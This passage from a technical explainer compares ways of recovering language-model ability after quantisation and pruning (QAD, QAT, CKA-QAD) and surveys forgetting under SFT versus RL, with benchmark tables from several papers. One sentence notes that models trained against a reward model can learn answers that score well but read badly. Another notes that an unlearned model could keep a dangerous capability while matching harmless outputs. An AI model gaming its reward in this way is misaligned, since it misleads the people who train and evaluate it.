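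Post-training quantisation (PTQ) does this rounding without any further training. It is often good enough for very large models. In the benchmarks that Xin and colleagues report, it lowered the scores of models with 253 billion and 671 billion parameters by at most 1.2 points. Smaller models can lose much more. The 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron Super fell from 46.0% to 32.3% on AIME25, a mathematics competition.

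Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) tries to repair the damage by training one copy of the original model, the student, to match another, the teacher. The teacher's full-precision weights stay fixed. The student also stores full-precision weights, but rounds them to the 4-bit grid every time it processes a text. Both copies process the same training text and assign probabilities to the next token at every position. The loss is the forward KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's.

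The gradient of this loss has to pass back through the rounding step, where a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same. Training therefore uses a *straight-through estimator*, which computes the gradient as if the rounding were not there. Small updates build up in the student's full-precision weights until some of those weights round to a different grid point. After training, the developer keeps only the rounded weights.

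Quantization-aware training (QAT) follows the same procedure without the teacher, using cross-entropy on example answers as its loss. Xin and colleagues trained on examples from each model's earlier supervised fine-tuning, on answers the original model had generated for prompts from its reinforcement learning, or on a mixture of the two. The runs used between 0.3 and 6 billion tokens.

### Distance from the original and benchmark scores

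For the 49-billion-parameter model, Xin and colleagues measured both losses on 5,000 examples they had held out of training.

| | KL from the original, nats | Cross-entropy on the labels, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0.408 |
| QAT | 0.311 | 0.408 |
| QAD | 0.004 | 0.416 |

QAT fully restored the model's cross-entropy, the measure it was trained on, but the QAT model's next-token probabilities ended up nearly 80 times as far from the original's as the QAD model's did. For comparison, the damaged model in the weather example, which gave "sunny" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.7, was only 0.085 nats from the original. Models with equal cross-entropy can behave differently because gains on some labels can offset losses on others.

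The benchmark scores mostly follow the same pattern. The later training of the first two models in the table was mostly SFT, while that of the last two relied more on reinforcement learning. GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA, and SciCode tests scientific programming. All scores are percentages.

| Model and test | Original | PTQ | QAT | QAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B, AIME25 | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
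| Llama Nemotron Super 49B, GPQA Diamond | 66.5 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B V2, AIME25 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B V2, IFEval | 90.3 | 89.8 | 86.2 | 89.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 71.6 | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, SciCode | 33.0 | 30.5 | 25.8 | 32.3 |
| AceReason Nemotron 7B, AIME25 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |
| AceReason Nemotron 7B, LiveCodeBench | 54.3 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 53.3 |

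QAT helped the 49-billion-parameter model, though less than QAD did. The other three models did worse with QAT than with no training, and AceReason's AIME25 score fell by a further 12.6 points. QAD did not recover every loss either. Nemotron 3 Nano scored 68.9% on LiveCodeBench both before and after QAD, compared with 72.1% for the original model.

QAT damaged the models trained with reinforcement learning because it trained them to imitate their weaker predecessors. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for good answers that it writes itself, so the process leaves no fixed set of example answers. Nvidia's examples came from an earlier SFT stage, before reinforcement learning had improved the models. QAD can use the same text safely because the target at each token comes from the finished model.

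This problem comes from the labels at least as much as from cross-entropy. As the first section showed, cross-entropy on tokens sampled from the original model has the same expected gradient as forward KL. QAT hurt Nemotron 3 Nano even though its training mixture included the model's own answers, but the mixture also contained the older examples. Xin and colleagues don't report a QAT run on self-generated answers alone, which would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the labels.

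Some task-specific objectives can also work for such models. In *QATFactory*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning with the 4-bit rounding already in place. Their models averaged 2.7 points higher on five mathematics benchmarks than models given ordinary reinforcement learning and then post-training quantisation (PTQ).

In Nvidia's experiments, QAT matched QAD on one model, a 12-billion-parameter vision-language model whose post-training was a single stage of SFT. The two versions scored within half a point of each other on five of six tests. But PTQ had lowered the model's scores on those five tests by at most 1.1 points, so neither method had much to recover.

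Two features of the experiments may make QAD look somewhat better than it is. From each run, Xin and colleagues took the ten checkpoints with the lowest validation loss, tested them on the benchmarks, and reported the one with the best average score. This favours trained models over PTQ, which produces only one model. They also report learning-rate sweeps for QAD but not for QAT, and the previous section showed how much forgetting under SFT depends on the learning rate.

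The sweeps show that output matching also needs a suitable learning rate. At 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the best rate, QAD left Nemotron Nano 9B V2 with 65.2% on AIME25, 4.6 points below PTQ. The vision-language model scored 47.6 on questions about infographics at 10⁻⁴ and 78.9 at 2 × 10⁻⁶. But AceReason did about as well at 10⁻⁴ as at 10⁻⁵.

### Partial and poor training data

Developers who compress someone else's model rarely have its training data. Xin and colleagues therefore tried QAD on AceReason with several kinds of text.

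| Training text | AIME24 | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.0 | 63.5 | 54.3 |
| None (PTQ) | 69.4 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| SFT examples, mathematics and code | 71.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| SFT examples, mathematics only | 71.0 | 61.7 | 53.1 |
| SFT examples, code only | 71.0 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Original model's answers to reinforcement-learning prompts | 71.9 | 61.3 | 52.6 |
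| The same, correct answers only | 70.5 | 61.6 | 52.3 |
| Text the original model wrote from a single start token | 70.1 | 60.9 | 52.4 |
| Random tokens | 68.6 | 60.0 | 51.7 |

Training on code alone restored mathematical ability almost as well as training on both code and mathematics. The student already has both abilities, and rounding changed weights that both probably use, so corrections learned on one kind of text can carry over to the other. Removing wrong answers from the training data did not help overall, since the teacher's probabilities are informative even where the text contains a mistake. Training on random tokens left the model's performance roughly where it was after PTQ, which suggests that QAD is stable on bad data but doesn't show that it works with any data.

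Nemotron 3 Nano was more sensitive to its training text. After QAD on only its own answers to reinforcement-learning prompts, it scored 82.7% on AIME25, below PTQ's 85.0%, while a mixture with SFT examples gave 87.9%. Training on the same answers alone gave the best GPQA Diamond score of any QAD run on that model, 73.9%. Xin and colleagues describe the three sources as comparable, which is true on average, but the difference on AIME25 would matter to a developer who cared about competition mathematics.

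Mathematics and code also have much in common, so transfer between them is weak evidence of transfer to less similar abilities. The partial-data test did not cover translation, refusal of harmful requests or instruction-following.

Replacing the original 9-billion-parameter model as teacher with a stronger, related 12-billion-parameter model lowered the student's AIME25 score from 71.5% to 69.8% and its LiveCodeBench score by 1.1 points. Xin and colleagues suggest that the student would need more data to move to a different distribution, and they recommend using the original model as the teacher.

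### Results from outside Nvidia

Nvidia designed NVFP4 and sells the chips that run it, so it has a commercial interest in showing that 4-bit models lose little. It also compared QAD with QAT only on its own models.

Xu and colleagues, at Together AI and two American universities, ran the broadest outside test of QAD, on models of 8 to 230 billion parameters. They measured the results in the software that companies use to serve models. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 68.9% after QAD in NVFP4, against 65.4% for the best PTQ method. The difference was larger in MXFP4, a related format in which each scale factor covers 32 numbers instead of 16, with 66.0% against 56.4%. They too found that training on code carried over strongly to mathematics. Training a LoRA addition instead of all the weights used 2.9 times less GPU memory but recovered less accuracy, and a higher rank did not close the gap.

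These results confirm that output matching recovers accuracy lost in rounding. They compare QAD with PTQ, so they don't test Nvidia's claim that output matching recovers more accuracy than training with a task-specific loss.

A team at PayPal also tested QAD. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Matching*, report scores for Nemotron 3 Nano under PTQ and QAD that equal Nvidia's to the decimal on all three benchmarks, so those scores shouldn't count as a second measurement. Their results on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, are new and less favourable:

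| Test | Original | PTQ | QAD | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25, % | 79.6 | 62.9 | 68.5 | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond, % | 63.2 | 58.8 | 59.5 | 16% |
| LiveCodeBench, % | 62.2 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 37% |

On AceReason, QAD had recovered between 57% and 69% of the loss on each test. The Qwen model is smaller and lost more in rounding, which may explain some of the difference, and Nvidia's engineers may have tuned their runs better. Either way, developers can't assume near-complete recovery for a new model.

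### Recovery after pruning

Matching the original model's outputs is harder after pruning than after quantisation, because pruning removes parts of the network, while quantisation only makes them less precise. In structured pruning, the kind that speeds up a model on ordinary hardware, the developer deletes whole layers (layerwise pruning) or some of the attention heads and neurons within each layer (widthwise pruning). The original model then serves as the teacher for the pruned model.

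In 2024, researchers on Nvidia's Minitron project pruned a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. They compared conventional retraining on next-token labels with distillation from the original model, and recommended distillation alone. When pruning removed many layers, they advised also matching the hidden states, which are the vectors that one layer passes to the next. The smaller models needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than models of the same size trained from scratch, though this reduction comes from pruning and distillation together. In 2025, Nvidia similarly reduced a 56-billion-parameter Nemotron-H model to 47 billion parameters and distilled it on 63 billion tokens.

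A second round of distillation can improve a model further. *Quantization-Aware Healing* (2026) distilled a model with half the parameters of its 120-billion-parameter teacher, first in 16-bit precision and then again from the same teacher while converting it to 4 bits. The 4-bit version was generally better than its 16-bit source. The paper attributes this to the extra training and doesn't claim that 4-bit weights are inherently better.

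The strongest evidence against relying on output matching comes from vision-language models. In *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*, Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026) pruned three such models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and trained each one with SFT, forward KL, reverse KL, or a penalty on the squared distance between the student's and the teacher's hidden states. With 15% of the language model's parameters removed, all four methods worked about equally well. When more were removed, SFT did better than every form of distillation. Reverse KL came closest, followed by forward KL and then hidden-state matching.

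The best recipe combined SFT with hidden-state matching, which was the worst method on its own. Hidden-state matching alone doesn't train the final step from hidden states to words, but SFT trains it using the labels. Adding a KL term brought no further gain and sometimes made results slightly worse. With SFT and hidden-state matching, LLaVA-v1.5-7B kept 98.1% of its average benchmark score after losing 15% of the language model's parameters, 96.4% after losing 30%, and 84.0% after losing 45%. Without any recovery training, the model that lost 45% kept only 32.4%.

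SFT did so much better here than in Nvidia's experiments because Huang and colleagues trained on the instruction data that the original models had learned from, so SFT in effect repeated the last stage of the original training. The same was largely true of Nvidia's vision-language model, the one for which QAT matched QAD. A developer whose model has gone through reinforcement learning, or whose training data is private, can't repeat that stage.

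Some odd failures also don't show up in the averages. The LLaVA model that kept 96.4% of its score described mangosteens as purple onions. At 60% pruning, the model still kept 78.1% of its score but described a woman when shown a picture of a dog dressed as the Mona Lisa.

Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, found almost no difference between distillation and SFT on pruned Llama models, but their experiment is weak evidence about which loss is better. Averaged over ten pruned models, accuracy was 39.2% after distillation, 38.8% after SFT and 38.8% with no recovery training. They used only 2.5 million tokens, less than a hundredth of the number in Nvidia's smallest QAD run, and SFT on that amount barely changed the scores. The teacher was Gemma 3 12B, a model from another family, so the distillation runs weren't restoring the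 original model's outputs.

Their measurements of the damage are more useful. Pruning 30% of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its IFEval score from 0.74 to 0.41, while knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly. At 50% pruning, 27% of responses to school mathematics problems were repetitive or incoherent, compared with 0.3% before pruning. One model kept adding threes to a person's age and then gave the answer as 9. Part of the apparent loss of mathematical ability is therefore a failure to produce a usable answer, as it was after SFT on narrow data.

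This affects which text a developer should use for recovery. In a larger set of distillation runs, Salim and colleagues found larger average gains from general instructions than from mathematics problems, though both gains were one point or less. PASER, a 2025 method for pruned models, uses the original model to choose the text. It finds the kinds of instruction on which the pruned model's probabilities have moved furthest from the original's, and puts more of those into the fine-tuning data.

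### Students too damaged or too small to match the teacher

Output matching assumes that the student can reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Suppose pruning has removed whatever let a model tell two contexts apart. In the first, the teacher gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and in the second it gives the reverse. The student has to give the same answer in both. If the contexts are equally common, its best option under forward KL is 0.5 for each word, and the remaining loss is

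0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

Further training does not reduce this. The student can regain the distinction only by using its remaining weights differently, and it may not have enough of them.

Huang and colleagues similarly argue that forward KL makes a heavily pruned student uncertain about everything because it has to cover all of the teacher's options, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on the main answer. This fits the order of the two KL losses in their results but doesn't really explain why SFT beat both, because SFT's cross-entropy loss is also a forward KL, up to a constant. A more likely reason is that the labels were mostly correct answers to questions like those in the benchmarks, so the student used its limited capacity for what the benchmarks measured. If so, SFT would lose some of its advantage on abilities that neither the labels nor the benchmarks covered.

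At 2 bits, the storage format can matter more than the training. Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond 4 bits* on Phi-4-mini, a model of about four billion parameters that averages 71.0% on seven question-answering tests. Simply rounding each weight to a 2-bit grid lowered the average to near the 29% expected from guessing. BitDistiller, which trains the whole rounded model against its original, reached 53.0%. A *vector codebook*, which replaces small groups of weights with entries from a learned list, reached 61.8% with no recovery training. Training those entries with a mixture of forward KL and cross-entropy raised the score to 63.8%.

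Distillation recovered about two of the nine points lost to the 2-bit codebook. Before recovery training, the codebook models kept about 90% of their question-answering accuracy across the model families. On tests that require generation, Phi-4-mini kept only 51% of its accuracy, while a much larger Qwen3 model kept all of its accuracy.

*Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) reports another uneven recovery. Reducing part of a model to 2 bits lowered its score on a small test of school mathematics from 56.3% to 1.5%. The researchers then trained LoRA additions to match the original model's outputs on 10,000 examples. This recovered much of the accuracy on other tasks, including some unlike the training text. Mathematics remained difficult to recover, and the researchers suggest it may also need task-specific training.

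Distillation can also do harm when the student already nearly matches its teacher. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), students trained on KL alone started 0.0015 to 0.012 nats from their teacher and typically ended 0.018 to 0.041 nats away on evaluation text. The gradient is zero at an exact match, but a student that starts close to one can still drift away during training. For large models that lose about a point in post-training quantisation, it may be better to leave the rounded weights alone.

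### Internal changes behind matching outputs

A KL loss on the outputs does not directly constrain how the student computes them. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the outputs unchanged. That swap is harmless, but a student could also match the teacher on the training text through a different computation that fails on other text.

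Tu and colleagues looked for such changes with centered kernel alignment (CKA). They ran the original and the quantised model on the same tokens and recorded the hidden states at a given layer. Let X and Y be the two tables of hidden states, with one row per token and each column's mean subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score depends on which tokens have similar hidden states. It equals 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation or an overall change of scale, so swapping neurons doesn't lower it. Tu and colleagues also trained students with an extra loss term that rewards high CKA, a method they call CKA-QAD.

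| Model and method | Average CKA | CKA at the last layer | AIME25, % | GPQA Diamond, % | LiveCodeBench, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano, PTQ | 0.993 | 0.983 | 85.0 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, QAD | 0.958 | 0.740 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 68.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, CKA-QAD | 0.994 | 0.985 | 88.3 | 72.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, PTQ | 1.00 | 0.99 | 62.9 | 58.8 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, QAD | 0.98 | 0.86 | 68.5 | 59.5 | 57.9 |
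| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, CKA-QAD | 0.99 | 0.97 | 72.3 | 61.1 | 59.8 |

QAD brought the outputs closer to the original model's but moved the hidden states further away, most of all in the last layer. Tu and colleagues argue that KL alone lets the student find shortcuts that damage complex reasoning. Their results give reason to doubt this, because PTQ preserved the hidden states almost perfectly but scored lower than QAD on five of six comparisons and tied on the sixth. High hidden-state similarity, as measured by CKA, evidently doesn't guarantee accuracy, and Tu and colleagues don't claim that it does.

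CKA-QAD's better scores are some evidence that the internal changes matter, but they could also come simply from the extra term giving the student more information from the teacher at every layer. The gains on Nemotron 3 Nano are small. The 3.8-point gain on Qwen's AIME25 score corresponds to about one more problem solved out of 30.

The way Tu and colleagues computed KL may add to the drift. To save memory, they used only the teacher's 8,192 most likely tokens and rescaled both models' probabilities to sum to 1 over that set. The loss therefore does not penalise the student for moving probability to tokens outside the set. A comparison with full-vocabulary KL would show whether this contributes to the fall in CKA.

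For compression, these internal changes matter only if they cause errors on some input, and benchmarks have shown few so far. They are a more serious concern in unlearning, where a model could retain a dangerous capability while matching the outputs of a model that lacks it. The CKA term adds little overhead for developers who want the extra constraint anyway. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it lengthened each training step by 0.5% and raised peak memory use by 7%.

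## Distance from the original model as a predictor of forgetting

Preserving abilities is harder in fine-tuning than in compression. The fine-tuned model has to differ from the original on the new task and stay close to it everywhere else, and the developer often has data only for the new task. Some researchers think this data is enough to predict forgetting. They expect a model to lose more of its other abilities the further its outputs on the new task move from the original model's.

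### Learning without Forgetting

The practice of using new-task data to protect old abilities goes back to image classifiers. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) started with networks that sorted photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories or Places365's 365 scene types. They then taught the networks new tasks, such as distinguishing 200 bird species, without using the old photographs.

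Before training, they ran the original network on every new image and recorded the probability it gave to each old category. They then added outputs for the new categories and trained the whole network to minimise

loss on the new labels + λ × mismatch with the recorded probabilities

where λ was usually 1. The mismatch is a cross-entropy between softened probabilities. Li and Hoiem softened them by taking the square root of each one and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which turns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20) and so gives unlikely categories more influence. Other measures of mismatch worked almost as well.

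The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost on the old task. Joint training uses both the old and the new photographs and labels.

| Old task, then new task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then everyday objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, then birds | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Places365, then birds | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
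| ImageNet, then handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

Matching the old outputs on new images cut the loss by more than half for objects and birds, but by much less for handwritten digits. Li and Hoiem expected this and included the digits to test it. A network can keep its old outputs for pictures of digits but change its outputs for pictures of dogs. Joint training lost almost nothing, so the network had enough capacity for both tasks.

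They also tried penalising changes to the weights, which worked less well. Their explanation is that many small changes in the weights can add up to a large change in the outputs. Cutting the learning rate of the shared layers to a tenth gave lower accuracy than their method on both bird classification and ImageNet.

### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback, the reward for each answer comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Its predictions are unreliable for unusual text, so a model can learn to write answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximise

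average reward − β KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ and q are the original and modified models' probabilities for whole answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty, which is a reverse KL. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the distribution that maximises the objective exactly:

q*(y) = p₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

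Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the last two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.5, the best distribution is about (0.24, 0.51, 0.25). With β = 0.05, it is almost exactly (0, 0.67, 0.33). The reward raises the total probability of the correct answers, but in both cases the second answer stays twice as likely as the third, as it was in the original model.

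The penalty is a form of output matching, and like Li and Hoiem's it applies only to new-task inputs.

### RL compared with SFT in RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, removed the penalty and found that RL still caused much less forgetting than SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For RL they used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes a group of answers to each question (64 in this study) and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

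For SFT, they used the same prompts with example answers written by DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting on MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval, two tests of common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande) and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. To compare the two methods, they trained dozens of models at different settings and plotted a Pareto frontier for each. *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, by Rajani, Gema and colleagues, illustrates the problem with comparing single runs. With the same mathematics problems and similar settings, their SFT model gained more on mathematics than their RL model but also lost more elsewhere.

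Along the RL frontier, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, even small gains in mathematics came with large drops in those scores. On chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved some of the old abilities at moderate accuracy but lost them quickly as accuracy neared its highest levels. Versions of the model with 7 and 14 billion parameters started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off under SFT on chemistry. A robot-control model that had learned to pick up a can also forgot less of that skill when it was trained to open and close drawers with RL rather than SFT.

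The comparison probably overstates SFT's disadvantage. The lowest SFT learning rate for the language models was 10⁻⁵, twice the rate at which Lin and colleagues saw severe forgetting in models of similar size. The example answers in mathematics and chemistry were also off-model data, and the harm from such data depends on the student. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma 3 12B than in Qwen3 14B. The Qwen student beat the RL models on GPQA Diamond.

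### Forward KL and other predictors

To look for the cause of the gap, Shenfeld and colleagues built a problem small enough for hundreds of training runs. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and of handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

In the digit task, the network only had to name a digit with the same parity as the one pictured. Any even digit was a correct answer for a picture of a 4, so many different output distributions could score 100%, just as many different texts can solve a mathematics problem. RL rewarded every correct answer, while SFT trained on arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

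For each measure of how far a network had moved, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from it. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL from the original, new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of absolute differences in probability), new task | 0.80 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
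| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities, L2 distance, new task | 0.56 |
| Activations (internal values), L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |

When forgetting was plotted against forward KL, RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve, including SFT runs with two different sets of arbitrary labels. The Fisher-weighted measure is close to what elastic weight consolidation penalises. Shenfeld and colleagues computed it on old-task inputs, and it still predicted forgetting much less well than a KL computed without those inputs. The difference between forward and reverse KL is small, so these results give little reason to prefer one direction.

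In the language models, forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. Their table of alternative predictors covers only the toy network, so it doesn't show that KL is the best predictor for language models. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the similarity of a language model's internal representations to the original's was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, where 1 is a perfect match. The two models had similar accuracy on the new task.

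### SFT with labels closer to the original

The correlation could come from some third factor, such as a high learning rate, that increases both KL and forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which they changed the SFT labels in the toy problem.

In one experiment, they calculated the labelling that scores 100% and stays as close as possible to the original network. For a picture of a 4, this means dropping the odd digits from the original network's probabilities and rescaling the even ones to sum to 1. A network trained with SFT on labels drawn from this distribution forgot less than one trained with RL. In the other experiment, they trained a network with SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network, and it matched the RL-trained network on both tasks to within noise.

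These are the strongest results in the paper because they show that SFT with the right labels can preserve old abilities as well as RL does. But they don't isolate KL as the cause. The network already assigns higher probability to labels close to the original model's outputs, so those labels also produce smaller gradients. Either the low KL or the smaller gradients could be protecting the old task.

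Chen and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the second one on language models. They saved the answers that a model wrote during GRPO training and used them for SFT. The resulting models gained slightly less and forgot slightly more than the GRPO models.

### On-policy data and negative examples

In RL, unlike in SFT, the model trains on its own current answers and also learns from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions.

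| | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Answers fixed in advance | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE amounts to SFT on whichever of the model's latest answers are correct. SimPO trains a model to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, and the incorrect answers here came from another model. 1–0 REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, reached the same accuracy as the other two with a smaller KL divergence from the original model. Training on wrong answers therefore does not seem to explain why RL forgets less, at least on this task.

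### When policy gradient finds the closest solution

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, RL finds the solution nearest to the original model. Suppose that there are finitely many possible answers, that the reward is 1 or 0, and that the distributions the model can represent form a convex family Π. Let P* be the set of distributions that always earn the reward. Then policy gradient, the general method of which GRPO is a variant, converges to

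π† = argmin KL(π ‖ p₀), over all π in both P* and Π

Of all the perfect solutions that the model can represent, π† has the smallest reverse KL from the original.

The proof treats each round of training as two steps. The first discards the wrong answers and rescales the rest, which turns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into (0, 0.67, 0.33). Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one is closest to the starting distribution in reverse KL. The second step fits the model to this target as closely as Π allows. Under the theorem's conditions, repeating the two steps leads to π†.

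Real training rarely reaches a perfect score. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives the distribution closest to the original model's for any given success rate. This distribution keeps the original proportions among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. The table applies this to the three-answer example at 90% accuracy and compares it with a model trained only on examples of the third answer.

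| | Probabilities | Reverse KL, nats | Forward KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distribution with 90% correct | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.79 | 1.03 |
| Model trained on the third answer | (0.1, 0.01, 0.89) | 1.72 | 1.74 |

Both models answer correctly equally often, but the second has almost lost a correct answer that the original used to give.

The theorem's conditions only partly describe a language model. A finite set of answers is realistic, since developers cap answer length. A reward of 1 or 0 fits automatically marked mathematics but not the graded scores used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The condition on Π fails because the full proof needs Π to be an exponential family, a class of distributions with a particular geometry, and Shenfeld and colleagues concede that neural networks do not generally form one.

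The proof also assumes that the second step fits its target exactly, or with errors whose sum is finite, whereas GRPO takes only one or two gradient steps on each batch. It further assumes that the model can represent a perfect solution and that it gives every answer some probability. These two assumptions conflict if any answer is wrong, because a perfect solution would give that answer zero probability, so a real model can only approach π†.

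Even when its conditions hold, the theorem applies only to the new task. The evidence linking a small KL divergence on that task to less forgetting elsewhere comes from the experiments.

### Retaining by Doing

Chen and colleagues, at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data by a different route. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They tested each model on the other two tasks, on competition mathematics and on two sets of safety prompts. For SFT, they used only correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

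| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Joshi and colleagues later overturned the largest drop in the table, 38.5 points, by using gentler training settings. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but only for SFT on a model's own answers, where it reduced forgetting and left the model short of the target accuracy even after ten passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues' result shows that on-policy data isn't necessary for learning without forgetting. On-policy methods may still be easier to use, since the one they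 tested was less sensitive to its settings than SFT.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of GRPO to see which mattered. Training without the KL penalty gave a similar balance of gain and drop, except for Llama models on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older method that does not compare each answer with the group's average, learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot almost as little on MMLU and Countdown. On IFEval they forgot somewhat more, with a drop of 7.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

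Forgetting depended a good deal on when the model generated its training answers. In a version of SFT called Self-SFT, the original model generated five answers to each prompt before training, and training used only the correct ones. This caused severe forgetting. When the model instead generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting and matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task.

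The Self-SFT result fits poorly with *RL's Razor*. Keeping only the original model's correct answers is the language-model equivalent of using the closest labelling in the toy problem, where SFT forgot less than RL. But when trained on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on the other tasks with Self-SFT, compared with 0.3 with GRPO. One possible explanation is that five samples don't represent the whole distribution. The model may have memorised those particular answers, especially at the high learning rate of 10⁻⁴ that Chen and colleagues used for their smallest models. It ended up far from the distribution that had supplied its labels, with a KL from the original of 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO.

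### The mode-seeking explanation

Chen and colleagues explain their results by KL direction. SFT minimises a forward KL to the distribution the answers come from, and RL with a penalty minimises a reverse KL to q*. This seems to predict the opposite of what they found, since minimising reverse KL lets rare behaviours disappear.

They tested the explanation on bell curves. The target distribution has an "old" peak for prior knowledge and a "new" peak for the task. If the model is a single bell curve that starts at the old peak, forward KL does forget less. By the time the model covers 90% of the new peak, it has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one, compared with 0.70 under reverse KL. But reverse KL forgets less if the model starts with two peaks, one near the old target and one partway to the new. It moves the second peak to the new target and leaves the first nearly unchanged. Forward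 KL takes probability from the old peak to cover the new one, which reduces the old overlap by 0.12. Reverse KL also begins to forget when the new peak is further away.

Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the two-peaked case, which seems right but is hard to check. The simulation's results may also reflect each method's target more than the direction of the KL. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar two-peak model mathematically. Training with forward KL on new data alone drives the old peak's weight to zero. Reverse KL preserves the old peak when the target explicitly includes the old behaviour. Forward KL also preserves it if the training data includes old examples, and the old peak's weight then exactly matches their share of the data. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) also makes the point that the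 outcome of a comparison like this depends on the target distributions as well as the objectives.

### Selective updates as a rival explanation

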